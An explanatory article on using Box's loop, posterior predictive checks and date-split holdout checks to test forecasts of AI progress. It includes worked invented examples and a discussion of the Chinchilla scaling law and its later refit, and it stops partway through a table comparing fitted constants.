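# Testing AI Scaling-Law and Trend Forecasts with Box's Loop and Posterior Predictive Checks

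## Box's loop and the forecasts it can test

Researchers often forecast AI progress by fitting a curve to past measurements, such as the error rates of a series of AI systems or the length of the tasks they can finish, and extending it beyond them. The curve's formula, together with assumptions about how the measurements scatter around it, is a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions about how data arise. Box's loop, named after the statistician George Box, is a way of working with such models. The analyst builds a model, infers its unknown numbers from data, looks for ways it fails, revises it, and repeats the process.

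The search for failures matters because a close fit to the past is weak evidence about the future. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. Another that starts at 1 with almost the same early growth, but follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 1,000, reaches 31, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By year fifteen, the first has reached 32,768 and the second about 970. A forecaster with five years of data could fit either curve almost perfectly and be wrong about year fifteen by a factor of more than thirty.

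### Estimation and criticism

Box thought of science as a back-and-forth between data and models, in which facts suggest a model, the model implies further facts, and the cycle repeats. In *Statistics for Discovery*, he recalled drawing this as a saw-tooth line in a 1955 paper with Youle. He developed the idea with collaborators in the 1960s and returned to it in *Science and Statistics* (1976). *Sampling inference, Bayes' inference, and robustness in the advancement of learning* (1980) divides the scientist's work into estimation, which is working out a model's unknown numbers while taking the model for granted, and criticism, which is checking whether taking it for granted was justified. The longer version that he read to the Royal Statistical Society that May, *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), ties each activity to one part of a single formula.

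Write M for the model's assumptions, θ for its unknowns and y for the data. Box counted the prior, meaning the probabilities the analyst gives to values of θ before seeing the data, as part of the model. The whole model is then a joint distribution over data and unknowns, and it factors like this:

p(y, θ | M) = p(θ | y, M) × p(y | M)

The first factor on the right is the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns given the data. Bayes' rule gives this distribution, which Box considered all that estimation needs. The second factor is the probability the model assigned to data like these before anyone collected them. Bayes' rule divides by this factor to compute the posterior, so the posterior always adds up to one, however badly the model fits the data. A forecaster can fit a straight line to points that lie on a circle and still get a well-defined posterior for the slope.

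*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) works through a small example. An analyst expects a success rate of about 0.2, with roughly the confidence that twenty earlier trials would justify, and then runs ten new trials. Three successes would be unremarkable, because outcomes no more probable than that one have a combined probability of 0.42 under the model. With eight successes, the same figure is 0.0013, and something is wrong, most likely the prior. Applying Bayes' rule to the eight successes doesn't reveal the problem. It gives a posterior with a mean of 0.4, between the expected rate of 0.2 and the observed rate of 0.8. Had the analyst been nearly certain of 0.2 beforehand, the posterior would have stayed near 0.2 whatever the trials showed.

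So model criticism requires the factor that Bayes' rule divides out. The analyst asks how often the model, if correct, would produce data as odd as the observed data. This question is about long-run frequencies, which Bayesian statisticians had mostly hoped to avoid. Box raised it with a group of them in Valencia in 1979, and their replies appear in *Bayesian Statistics* (1980), the proceedings edited by Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues.

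Anthony O'Hagan agreed that every analysis should challenge its own assumptions, but objected to the method. He argued that a low probability for the data counts against a model only if some believable rival gives the data a higher probability, so the analyst should compare the two models directly and stay within Bayes' rule. Adrian Smith added that every diagnostic check already implies a family of rival models. Someone who checks for outliers, for example, already has in mind a model that produces them. William Eddy raised the more practical concern that an analyst who notices something strange in the data and then invents a measure of it will find that the data score high on that measure.

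Box answered that however many rival models an analyst compares, the result is still conditional on the last set of assumptions. He illustrated this with a story about asking a hotel manager whether he will catch his plane. The manager says he will if the taxi is on time, which it will be if the driver gets up early enough, which he will if his wife remembers to wake him. Box later gave a numerical example. Suppose an analyst considers three models and finds posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third seems clearly best. But if a fourth model that nobody thought of is a thousand times more probable than the other three together, the third model's probability falls to about 0.001 when the fourth is included.

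Box makes the stronger case on the central question, and his argument applies directly to forecasting. Comparing an exponential curve with two alternatives can show which of the three is least bad, but not that all three are wrong. His critics were right, though, that a check can detect only the kind of failure it is designed to find, so a search for outliers can miss a gentle bend. Eddy's worry also applies to anyone who notices a kink in a published trend and then devises a test for kinks.

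In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) argued that an analyst should draw conclusions from the posterior only after checks have failed to discredit the model. They tried this on a textbook problem with ten observations, whose average and spread both agreed well enough with the prior. But the textbook gave only those two summaries, so Bailey and Box could not examine the residuals, the gaps between individual observations and the model's expectation, to test whether the assumed bell-shaped scatter was right. Someone who sees only a forecast's headline growth rate, without the data points behind it, can't examine the residuals either.

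### The loop, step by step

The name "Box's loop" and its current form come from David Blei's *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat* (2014). Blei described his version as an attempt to revive Box's approach for an era when computers can fit far more elaborate models.

In the building step, the analyst turns what they know or suspect about the subject into a statistical model. For a forecast of AI progress, the model might be that the logarithm of the score rises in a straight line with time, and each system lands above or below the line at random. The inference step combines the model with data to produce the posterior, which in this example is a range of plausible slopes, each with a probability. Averaging the model's predictions over those slopes gives the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of new data that the fitted model implies. In the criticism step, the analyst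 compares this distribution with real observations to find where the two disagree. The analyst then uses those disagreements to revise the model and repeats the cycle, or, if satisfied with the model, stops and puts it to use.

Blei lists several tools for criticizing a model, including prediction of unseen data and the posterior predictive check, which compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Box's own procedure differed slightly because he computed the model's predictions from the prior alone, before any data arrived. Blei also separates criticism from model selection, which means choosing the best model from a list. Criticism is useful even to an analyst who has time to build only one model, because it shows where that model fails.

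*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2013) describes a real example of Box's loop, in which Andrew Gelman and other colleagues modelled the link between American voters' income and voting Republican. Their first model let states differ in their overall support for Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Plotting the survey answers against the fitted curves for each state showed that this assumption was wrong. The team then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the improved model also failed, and they expanded it again. They never computed the probability that any of these models was true.

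Gelman and Shalizi go further and take it as agreed that every model used in social science is false, so an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. If so, it is not very useful to ask whether a forecast's model fails. Blei asks instead, "Is my model good enough in the ways that matter?" For a forecast, the far end of the curve is what matters. A model may serve well even if it misses some early, obscure systems, as long as it tracks the most recent ones. A model that fits the early systems but misses the recent ones is much more worrying.

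### Scaling laws and trend forecasts

People fit two main kinds of curve to AI progress, and Box's loop is much easier to apply to one than to the other.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI system's performance to its size, its training data or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a language model, a common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

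Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 0.69.

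The usual formula is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If loss equals a constant times compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. A loss of 3.00 becomes 2.67, and another tenfold increase in compute lowers it to 2.38. Researchers plot such data on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as from 10 to 100. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

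To find a scaling law, a developer fixes a training recipe (the network design, text mix and training procedure), trains a series of mostly small systems that differ in size or quantity of data, and measures the loss of each. This is an experiment, so if the curve looks doubtful at some point, the developer can train another system there to check. Box had this sort of inquiry in mind when he advised spending no more than a quarter of the budget on the first round of an experiment, since the first round nearly always shows what the second should be.

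A trend forecast is a curve fitted to some measure of AI progress against date and extended forward. Most trend forecasts assume exponential growth, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Exponential growth also plots as a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Its speed can be described by the doubling time. Something that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and 256-fold in four years. Small errors in the doubling time compound, so something that doubles every seven months grows only about 116-fold in four years.

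Each point in a trend is a different AI system, often from a different company, with its own design, data and budget, and the people measuring them may have changed their test along the way. The date stands in for everything that changed over time, including how much developers chose to spend, but causes none of it. Forecasters also have to wait for new observations. Box conceded that his cycle sometimes runs slowly, and gave the example of weathering trials for paint, where each phase takes five to ten years. Trend forecasts are closer to those trials than to laboratory experiments. Blei extends the loop to observational data, so it still applies to trend forecasts, but the critic can use only the points that happen to be available.

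A scaling law contains no dates, so it cannot predict by itself what loss a developer will reach by a given year. That prediction also requires a trend forecast of how much compute the developer will use by then.

### How a forecast goes wrong

When new results miss a forecast, the curve may be wrong, the noise model may be wrong, or the process that produced the data may have changed. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to tell them apart.

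A wrong curve has the wrong shape for a process that has not changed. Suppose that loss falls towards a floor of 1.5, because no system can predict text perfectly, and that it measures 3.00, 2.56 and 2.25 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. A pure power law through the first and last points misses the middle one by about 1.5 percent. Extended to a million units, it predicts a loss of 1.27, which is below the floor, while the true curve gives 1.69. More data over a wider range would expose the bend, and a better formula would correct the forecast.

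If a forecast models the noise wrongly, its central line may still be fine, but its stated uncertainty will be wrong. Suppose twenty AI systems come in four families of five, and the members of each family share exactly the same quirks. The systems then amount to four pieces of evidence rather than twenty, and the correct margin of error on their average is more than twice what the usual formula gives. A forecaster who overlooks this will publish a range that is too narrow, and outcomes will fall above and below it too often.

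The remaining possibility is a structural break, a lasting change in the data-generating process that makes the old fitted relation wrong. This process is whatever produces the observations, which here includes the decisions of AI developers. For example, if spending on the largest training runs doubles each year and computation per dollar grows by half, training compute triples each year and doubles about every seven and a half months. If spending then levels off, only the growth in computation per dollar remains, and the doubling time rises to more than twenty months. The original curve and noise model were both right for their period, and the earlier data could not have revealed a change that had not happened yet. The Lucas critique in economics is a closely related warning that relations fitted under one policy can fail when the policy changes. Scaling laws can also break whenever a developer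 abandons the training recipe that the experiments held fixed.

In practice, the cases are hard to tell apart. If one new system is far above a trend line, the line may have needed an upward bend all along, the scatter may be wider than the forecaster assumed, or developers may have found a way to make faster progress that they will keep using. One point is not enough to show which explanation is right. If later points also fall above the line, scatter alone becomes less likely, but a bend that was always there can look like a recent break for a long time. To distinguish the two, the forecaster usually needs evidence from outside the series, such as what the developers spent or how they changed their training.

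## How predictive checks work and why they need held-out data

In a posterior predictive check (PPC), the analyst simulates data from the fitted model and sees whether they look like the real data.

In an invented example, a measure of AI progress on a logarithmic scale takes the values 0.1, 0.9, 2.1, 2.9 and 4.0 at times −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A forecaster models it as a straight line plus bell-shaped noise. The best-fitting line is 2.0 + 0.98x, where x is the time, and the points scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

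### The steps of a check

Five points don't pin down the line exactly, so the posterior covers a range of intercepts, slopes and noise levels. Simulated data should reflect that range as well as the noise itself. The posterior predictive distribution does this by averaging over the posterior:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

In this formula y is the observed data, θ stands for the unknowns, and y_rep is a replicated dataset, meaning one of the same size that the model might have produced. Analysts rarely solve the integral. They simulate instead, using a procedure that Blei sets out:

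1. Draw one value of θ from the posterior. For the line, this is an intercept, a slope and a noise level.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model with that θ, which here means five new values at the same five times.
3. Compute the test statistic T, a number that measures one kind of misfit, on the simulated dataset.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, then see where T for the real data falls among the simulated values.

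The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

A p-value near 0 means that the fitted model rarely produces a statistic as large as the real one, and a p-value near 1 means that it rarely produces one as small. If a miss in either direction would matter, the analyst doubles the smaller of p and 1 − p to get a two-sided p-value.

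The choice of T determines what the check can find. A forecaster who worries that the series bends can multiply the five values by 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 and add the results. The sum is zero for any straight series and positive for one that curves upwards. For the real series, the sum is 0.2. Under a flat prior, which favours no particular intercept, slope or order of magnitude of noise, about 66 percent of simulated datasets bend at least that much in either direction. So the five points give no reason to suspect a bend. They might still contain an outlier, but the forecaster would need another statistic, such as the largest residual, to check for one.

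### From Box's prior to Rubin's posterior

Box's 1980 check has the same logic but compares the observed statistic with a different reference distribution, the prior predictive distribution p(y | M). Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, kept Box's framework but used the posterior predictive distribution instead. Irwin Guttman had proposed the same thing in 1967.

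In Blei's paraphrase, Rubin reasoned that researchers who repeated their data collection would expect the new data to resemble the old, and that a suitable model, once fitted, should approximate the distribution of such repeated data. The real dataset should then look like a typical draw from that distribution. The guide to Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, treats Box's and Rubin's checks as cases of one method, differing only in that Box's reference distribution conditions on no data and Rubin's conditions on the observed data.

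Rubin's version is often the only practical one. Under a flat prior, every slope from minus infinity to plus infinity is equally plausible, so the prior implies no usable distribution of data to compare with the observed data. After a few observations the posterior is usually well behaved, so the analyst can simulate data from it.

The posterior has already moved towards the data, which makes the data look less odd. In Box's example of success rates, the chance of eight or more successes in ten trials was 0.0013 under the prior. Under the posterior, which takes those trials into account, the chance of eight or more in a fresh set of ten is 0.026, twenty times as high.

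*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) extended the method to statistics that depend on the unknown parameters θ as well as the data. The classic example is the chi-squared statistic, which divides each observation's squared difference from its expected value by its variance, then adds up the results. Because the expected value and variance depend on θ, the analyst uses each posterior draw of θ to compute the statistic for both the simulated data and the real data, then counts how often the simulated value is larger.

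In the blog post *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) recalled thinking of averaging a chi-squared statistic over the posterior and describing the idea to Rubin, his thesis adviser. Rubin pointed out that his own 1984 paper had this kind of check. Gelman then wrote an article with Meng and Stern, which several journals rejected before *Statistica Sinica* published it.

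### Using the data twice

In a PPC, the forecaster judges a model by the same data used to fit it, so the model can pass simply because the fit matches the chosen statistic automatically. Suppose the forecaster uses the slope of the best-fitting line as T. The simulated slopes scatter evenly around 0.98, the slope of the real data, so half of them are larger and p is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 for any other five numbers, even random ones.

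Moran, Blei and Ranganath analyse a similar case in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. An analyst assumes that the data follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known variance, but they actually follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces such extreme values that the sample average does not converge as the sample grows. With the average as the test statistic, the p-value approaches 0.5 in large samples whether the data are normal or Cauchy, because the check only compares the sample average with the posterior mean, and those two are close whatever the data look like. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that a different statistic, such as the maximum, would expose the problem.

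Most statistics are less extreme than these, but they have the same two problems in a milder form. The first is poor calibration. A check is calibrated if its p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is correct, so that values below 0.05 turn up 5 percent of the time. Posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around 0.5, so an analyst who gets 0.1 can't tell whether this is a one-in-ten event or a much rarer one. The second problem is low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting a wrong model.

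A PPC can miss a poor fit with one statistic and detect it with another. In 1882 Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the time light took to travel 7,442 metres. The results have a long tail of low values that a normal distribution doesn't reproduce. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, fitted a normal distribution to them and ran PPCs with several statistics. The checks on the mean and standard deviation, which the fit adjusts directly, missed the problem, with two-sided p-values of 0.996 and 0.944. The check on the 5th percentile, which the fit doesn't adjust directly, detected it, with a p-value of 0.004.

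Some statisticians have tried to correct the p-value after computing it, by running the same check on many simulated datasets and ranking the real p-value among the results. Moran and colleagues show that this restores calibration but doesn't add power. If a check produces nearly the same p-values for normal and Cauchy data, ranking them can't distinguish the two.

### The case for checking against the original data

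Gelman and Shalizi defend PPCs by rejecting the critics' standard of calibration. Calibration controls how often an analyst rejects a correct model, but they think no model in social science is correct. They want to learn how a model fails, so they recommend choosing a statistic that is sensitive to the specific error that would undermine a given conclusion, and they prefer graphs to p-values.

They also take a low p-value to show that the data violate something the model implies, but a high one to show only that the feature being checked would be unsurprising if the model were true. A high p-value supports the model only if a false model would probably have failed the check. By that standard, a p-value of 0.5 for the slope of a fitted line doesn't support the model, because fitting makes the line match the data's slope even if the model is false.

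In the 2014 discussion on his blog, Gelman denied that there was any calibration problem, because the p-value is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the observed data. In another post, *The house is stronger than the foundations*, he called the uniform distribution of p-values "a property that makes no sense to me".

In one of Blei's examples, Belin and Rubin modelled how quickly people with and without schizophrenia responded in a psychological task. They checked three features of the data: the largest and smallest variance among the people with schizophrenia, and the average variance within one person. Data simulated from their first model clearly failed to match the real values, so they built three more models, each more complex than the last, and the simulations came closer. They did all this with a single dataset, then chose one model to assess on future data.

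Oliver Maclaren, whose letter prompted the second of Gelman's posts, argued that using the data twice can be harmless. Fitting a simple model uses only a few summaries of the data, such as an average and a slope, so a check that uses only the remaining information avoids reusing those summaries. A theorem by James Robins and colleagues, which Moran and colleagues cite, supports this. Posterior predictive p-values are uniform if the test statistic is independent of the parameter estimates. If the two are perfectly correlated, the p-value approaches 0.5 whether or not the model is right. In a complicated model, though, it is hard to know which statistics are independent of the estimates.

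Gelman and Shalizi's defence works for someone who wants a better description of existing data, but it helps a forecaster much less. A model can reproduce every feature of the past data that anyone thought to check and still predict badly beyond that data.

### Holdout predictive checks

The holdout predictive check (HPC) of Moran and colleagues changes one thing. The analyst splits the data into a part for fitting, y_obs, and a part for testing, y_new. The analyst then draws θ from the posterior given y_obs alone, simulates a dataset the size of y_new from each draw, and compares the simulated statistics with the real one from the held-out part:

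p = Pr( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

Moran and colleagues prove that this p-value is uniform in large samples when the model is correct. To see why, consider a simple average, with n observations in each part, noise of known variance σ², and a flat prior. The simulated averages scatter around the average of y_obs with variance 2σ²/n, half from uncertainty about the true mean and half from noise in the simulated data. The gap between the averages of y_new and y_obs also has variance 2σ²/n, because each average has an independent error with variance σ²/n. The average of y_new is therefore equally likely to land at any percentile of the simulated averages. A PPC instead compares the average of y_obs with simulated averages centered on that same value, so its p-value is always 0.5.

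The general theorem covers statistics that become normally distributed in large samples. It assumes that the observations are independent and that the posterior becomes approximately normal and narrows around the true values. For other statistics, Moran and colleagues used simulations, in which the p-values were mostly close to uniform.

Their main example is ridge regression, a way of fitting a model with many coefficients to few observations. They generated 50 observations from a model with 100 coefficients. They set five of the coefficients to 3.5 and drew the other 95 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In ridge regression, the prior pulls every coefficient towards zero, and its variance, c, controls how strongly. A small c pulls strongly and gives reasonable estimates, but a large c lets the model fit the noise in the 50 observations, so the estimated coefficients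 end up far from the true ones.

Moran and colleagues ran both checks for a range of c, using the chi-squared statistic. At small values of c, both checks correctly kept the model. At large values, the HPC p-value fell towards 0, while the PPC p-value stayed near 0.5 for every c. Correcting the PPC afterwards didn't help. A model that has fitted the noise in its data will match that data closely, so the failure shows only on held-out data.

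The same thing happened with real text. Moran and colleagues fitted topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of themes, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. The HPC began to reject the model above 200 topics, while the PPC p-value was still close to 0.5 at 1,000 topics. In a separate test, they fitted a linear model to data with curved relationships. The PPC rejected it 12.6 percent of the time and the HPC 63.2 percent.

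Li and Huggins independently devised the same check, which they call a single split predictive check. They also found that an earlier version, which Ranganath and Blei proposed in 2019, was not calibrated, and Moran and colleagues corrected it. Li and Huggins's main contribution is working out what the check misses.

With normal data and the average as the statistic, they show that in large samples the check's power depends only on the ratio of the true scatter to the scatter the model assumes. If the true scatter is twice the assumed one, a two-sided check at the 5 percent level rejects the model about a third of the time, and more data doesn't raise that rate. If the true scatter is half the assumed one, the check rejects the model less than once in ten thousand tries. A forecaster can therefore almost always pass by publishing very wide ranges, unless the critic also tests a statistic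 that measures spread. Similarly, in Moran and colleagues' topic models, using too few topics made the predictive distribution so broad that the HPC didn't reject the model.

For subtler errors, Li and Huggins propose a divided check. The analyst divides the data into many groups, runs a split check within each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniformly distributed. With enough data, this detects even scatter that is narrower than the model assumes. They recommend it only for very large datasets. It found no problem in Newcomb's 66 measurements, with p-values from 0.20 to 0.59, and would be no more likely to find one in a trend based on a few dozen AI systems.

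Splitting also leaves less data for fitting and for testing, and the result depends partly on which observations land in which part. For the standard deviation of Newcomb's data, the single split check gave a p-value of 0.000, while the PPC gave 0.944. For the 95th percentile, the split check gave 0.762 and the PPC gave 0.010. Since the two checks can disagree in either direction, a forecaster has reason to run both.

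### Splitting by date or by size

These guarantees assume that the held-out data come from the same process as the data used to fit the model. Moran and colleagues state this as an assumption that the process is stationary, meaning its behaviour doesn't change over time. The assumption is easy to satisfy if the analyst picks the held-out points at random, because any change over the period then affects both sets of data alike.

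For the same reason, a random split is a poor test of a forecast. Most held-out points then fall between fitted points, so the model only has to interpolate, whereas a forecast has to extend from data on one side. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) makes this point about removing one value at a time from a time series.

Li and Huggins show how much this can matter, using the delays of 327,346 flights that left New York City in 2013. Their model predicted delays from the month, the day of the week and the distance, and their test statistic was based on the average delay. With the same model, data and statistic, the PPC gave a p-value of 0.132, and a split that held out flights from across the whole period gave 0.626. Fitting the model to the first half of the data and testing it on the rest gave 0.000. The divided check also rejected the model when the held-out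 flights came from across the period, so the model already had a subtle flaw, which extrapolation made obvious.

Li and Huggins got a similar result for the number of births per day in the United States from 1969 to 1988. They checked the correlations between births on days up to 30 days apart. An elaborate model with seasonal, weekly and day-of-year effects passed many of the PPCs and many of the checks with interleaved data. When they held out the later years, the model failed for every gap of one day or more. They suggest splitting the data in time order when the purpose is medium- or long-term prediction.

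For a scaling law, the same reasoning means holding out the largest systems. The invented losses from earlier, 3.00, 2.56 and 2.25, flatten towards a floor. A power law through the first two predicts a final loss nearly 3 percent too low. That is about twice the error at the middle point when the curve runs through the first and last points instead. The error in the prediction grows as the forecaster extends the curve.

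If the data are split at random, a low p-value is evidence against the model as a description of the period. If they are split by date, it could also mean that the process changed after the split. A forecaster needs the model to be right and the process to stay the same, so it is right to test both assumptions together, but the p-value doesn't show which one failed.

A single date split also gives only one verdict, which may depend on where the analyst made the cut. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe a way to use many cuts. The analyst fits the model to the first L observations and predicts the next M, then adds one observation to the fit and predicts again, and so on to the end of the series of N observations. The total score is the sum of the logarithms of the probability densities that the model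 gave to what happened next:

ELPD_LFO = Σ log p(y_{i+1}, …, y_{i+M} | y_1, …, y_i), summed from i = L to N − M

Bürkner and colleagues applied leave-future-out (LFO) cross-validation to 98 annual measurements of Lake Huron's water level, starting the predictions after the first 20 years. Their model's expected log predictive density (ELPD), where higher is better, was −93.5 for predictions one year ahead. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each year from all the others, gave −88.9, overstating how well the model forecasts. In their simulations, leave-one-out scores were too optimistic for every kind of series except a constant one, and the problem was worst for series with a trend, which AI progress data nearly always have.

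The number of steps, M, should match how the forecast will be used. Someone who wants to forecast four years ahead should test predictions four years ahead, but a short series allows few such tests. If the first fit needs five of ten annual observations, only two tests are possible, one on years six to nine and the other on years seven to ten, so they share three of their four years.

### How scores differ from checks

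The leave-future-out total and ELPD-LOO, its leave-one-out counterpart, are both cross-validation scores, which measure how well a model fitted to part of the data predicts the rest. ELPD-LOO is the sum of log p(y_i | all the other observations). These scores measure something different from a predictive check, although people often present them as evidence that a forecast is sound.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance expects a log score of −0.61 from reporting 70 percent and −0.76 from exaggerating to 90 percent. Bürkner and colleagues prefer the log score to root mean squared error, the usual summary of how far predictions miss, because the log score evaluates the whole predictive distribution and root mean squared error evaluates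 only its central value.

A score is mainly useful for comparing models. We can't tell much from the −93.5 for Lake Huron about whether the model is any good until we have another model's score on the same data. With a predictive check, we can evaluate one model by itself.

A predictive check and a log score can favor different models. Suppose the next value in the invented series, at time 3, is 5.5. The straight line predicts about 4.94, and its two-sided p-value is 0.04. A rival model ignores the growth and predicts that values will keep scattering around 2.0. It treats past growth as noise, so its predictive range is very wide and its p-value for 5.5 is 0.11. At the 5 percent level, a check rejects the line but not the rival. Yet the line gave 5.5 about 2.4 times the probability density that the rival did, so it has the better log score. The check alone would lead a forecaster to prefer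 the worse model, while the score alone would not show that the line had started to fail.

### A straight line that speeds up

Now suppose growth in the invented series really has risen, from about 1 per step to 1.5, so the values at times 3 and 4 are 5.5 and 7.0. The forecaster has fitted the line to the first five points and held out these two, so this check is an HPC with a split by date.

With a flat prior, the prediction for a new point is a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is the five observations minus the two coefficients of the line. This looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, because the forecaster has had to estimate the noise from very little data. Its centre at time x is 2.0 + 0.98x, and its width is

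0.11 × √(1 + 1/5 + x²/10)

The 1 under the root accounts for noise in the new observation, the 1/5 for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The slope term matters more the further ahead the forecast is. At time 3, the centre is 4.94 and the width is 0.16. The observed 5.5 is 3.5 widths above the centre, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. At time 4, the centre is 5.92 and the width is 0.18. The observed 7.0 is 5.9 widths above the centre, and the p-value is about 0.01.

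Each of those p-values tests one point on its own. An error in the estimated slope would push both predictions off in the same direction, so the two points aren't independent evidence. A joint test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.02. These p-values don't depend on a large-sample approximation, because they would be exactly uniformly distributed, even with five points, if the line and its normal noise had continued unchanged.

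The jump at time 3 is five times the typical scatter, so the evidence looks stronger on a plot than it is. If the forecaster had known the noise level exactly, a miss of 3.5 widths would have had a p-value of about 0.0004. Much of the difference between that and 0.04 arises because the series is short, which leaves the noise level uncertain.

No check on the first five points could have revealed the change in growth rate, because it happened after them. The bend statistic's p-value of 0.66 correctly indicated no bend, since those points lie close to a straight line.

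A PPC can also use all seven points, but it is less sensitive. A line fitted to all seven has a slope of 1.14, and the scatter around it rises from 0.11 to 0.30 because the fit treats the acceleration as noise. The simulated datasets are therefore noisier, and many bend by chance. With the equivalent bend measure for seven points, the two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

The PPC works in this case if the forecaster follows Maclaren's advice to check only what the fit has left over. The forecaster can divide the bend in each dataset, real or simulated, by that dataset's scatter around its best-fitting parabola. The resulting statistic no longer depends on the noise level, and the p-value drops to about 0.01. But a forecaster who thinks of measuring bend only after seeing the last two points has done what Eddy warned Box about. Even a fair p-value of 0.01 would not show whether growth jumped after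 time 2 or had been curving gently upwards all along. Change-point tests, which estimate when a series changed, also need observations from after the change.

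## The Chinchilla loss law and its refit

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger language model and more training text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses. The formula became known as the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test their recommended split.

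### Building the formula

The law gives the final loss of a language model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the lowest loss possible. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Because these terms are added, increasing D lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small language model as for a large one.

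Training compute C is about 6ND, so choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N). A larger N shrinks the second term but leaves fewer tokens, which raises the third. To find the best N, substitute C/(6N) for D and set the derivative of the loss to zero. This gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as the matching 1 percent cut in tokens would raise it. Solving for N and D gives two power laws in compute:

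N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute.

### The original fit

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the five constants that made the gaps between predicted and observed log loss as small as possible. They measured the gaps with the Huber loss, which squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few strange runs don't dominate the fit. No equation gives the best constants directly, so they used L-BFGS, an algorithm that starts from a guess and improves it step by step until further steps hardly help. It can settle on constants that are better than nearby alternatives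 but not the best overall, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result. To get intervals, they repeated the fit 100 times on random samples of 80 percent of the runs.

The fit gave a = 0.46, with an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated a in two ways that didn't use the formula. First, they found the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they trained language models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and fitted a parabola to each set to find the best size, which gave 0.49.

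These differences mattered at the scale of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters that took about 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train. For that much compute, the lowest-loss method gave a best size of 67 billion parameters and the formula gave 40 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the gap was real. They had seen a slight curve in how the best size grew with compute, and they believed the Huber loss gave more weight to the largest runs, where the curve was visible.

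Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, close to what the other two methods recommended. It beat Gopher on almost every task. This was good evidence that Gopher was too large, but it didn't show whether 40 or 67 billion parameters was better, because the comparison didn't include a 40-billion-parameter model.

### The refit

Hoffmann and colleagues hadn't released the losses of their individual runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) of the research group Epoch AI recovered 245 of them from a scatter plot in the original paper. The plot was a vector graphic, so the file held the coordinates and colour of every point. The coordinates gave each run's model size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. *Chinchilla Scaling* set aside five runs with unusually high losses and very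 little training text for their model size, then fitted the same formula to the other 240.

The table compares their constants with two versions of the original ones, those printed in the paper and those given to more digits in comments in its source file. The last four rows come from putting each set of constants into the formulas above.

| | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
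| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.513 |
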